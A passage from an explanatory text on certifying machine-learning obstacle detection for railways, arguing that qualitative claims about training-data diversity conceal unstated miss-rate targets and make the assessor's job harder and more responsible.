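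A qualitative argument can hide more. Two assessors could agree that the training data are "sufficiently diverse" while one imagines a miss rate of 10^-2 and the other 10^-5, and neither has to state a number. The system's target also limits the model's miss rate even if nobody writes that limit down. In the earlier train example, where only the model can detect an obstacle, the limit is one miss in 10,000 encounters.

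The qualitative approach is therefore easiest to defend when the system does not need the model to be very reliable. If a conventional protection system handles most demands and the model has to handle only nine in ten of the rest, moderate doubts about the data are tolerable. But such a loose target is also easy to test, so there is little reason not to state it. If the target is 10^-4 and there is no other protection, an assessor who accepts an argument without a number is accepting a demanding reliability claim that nobody has stated.

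Whichever approach a supplier chooses, the assessor's job becomes harder. An assessor can check compliance with a table of methods by confirming that the developers carried out each one. But the assessor needs to understand both the model and the railway to judge whether a collection of images represents a railway line or whether an argument about fog is convincing. The assessor also takes on more responsibility, because showing that the supplier had followed the prescribed methods would no longer be enough after an accident.
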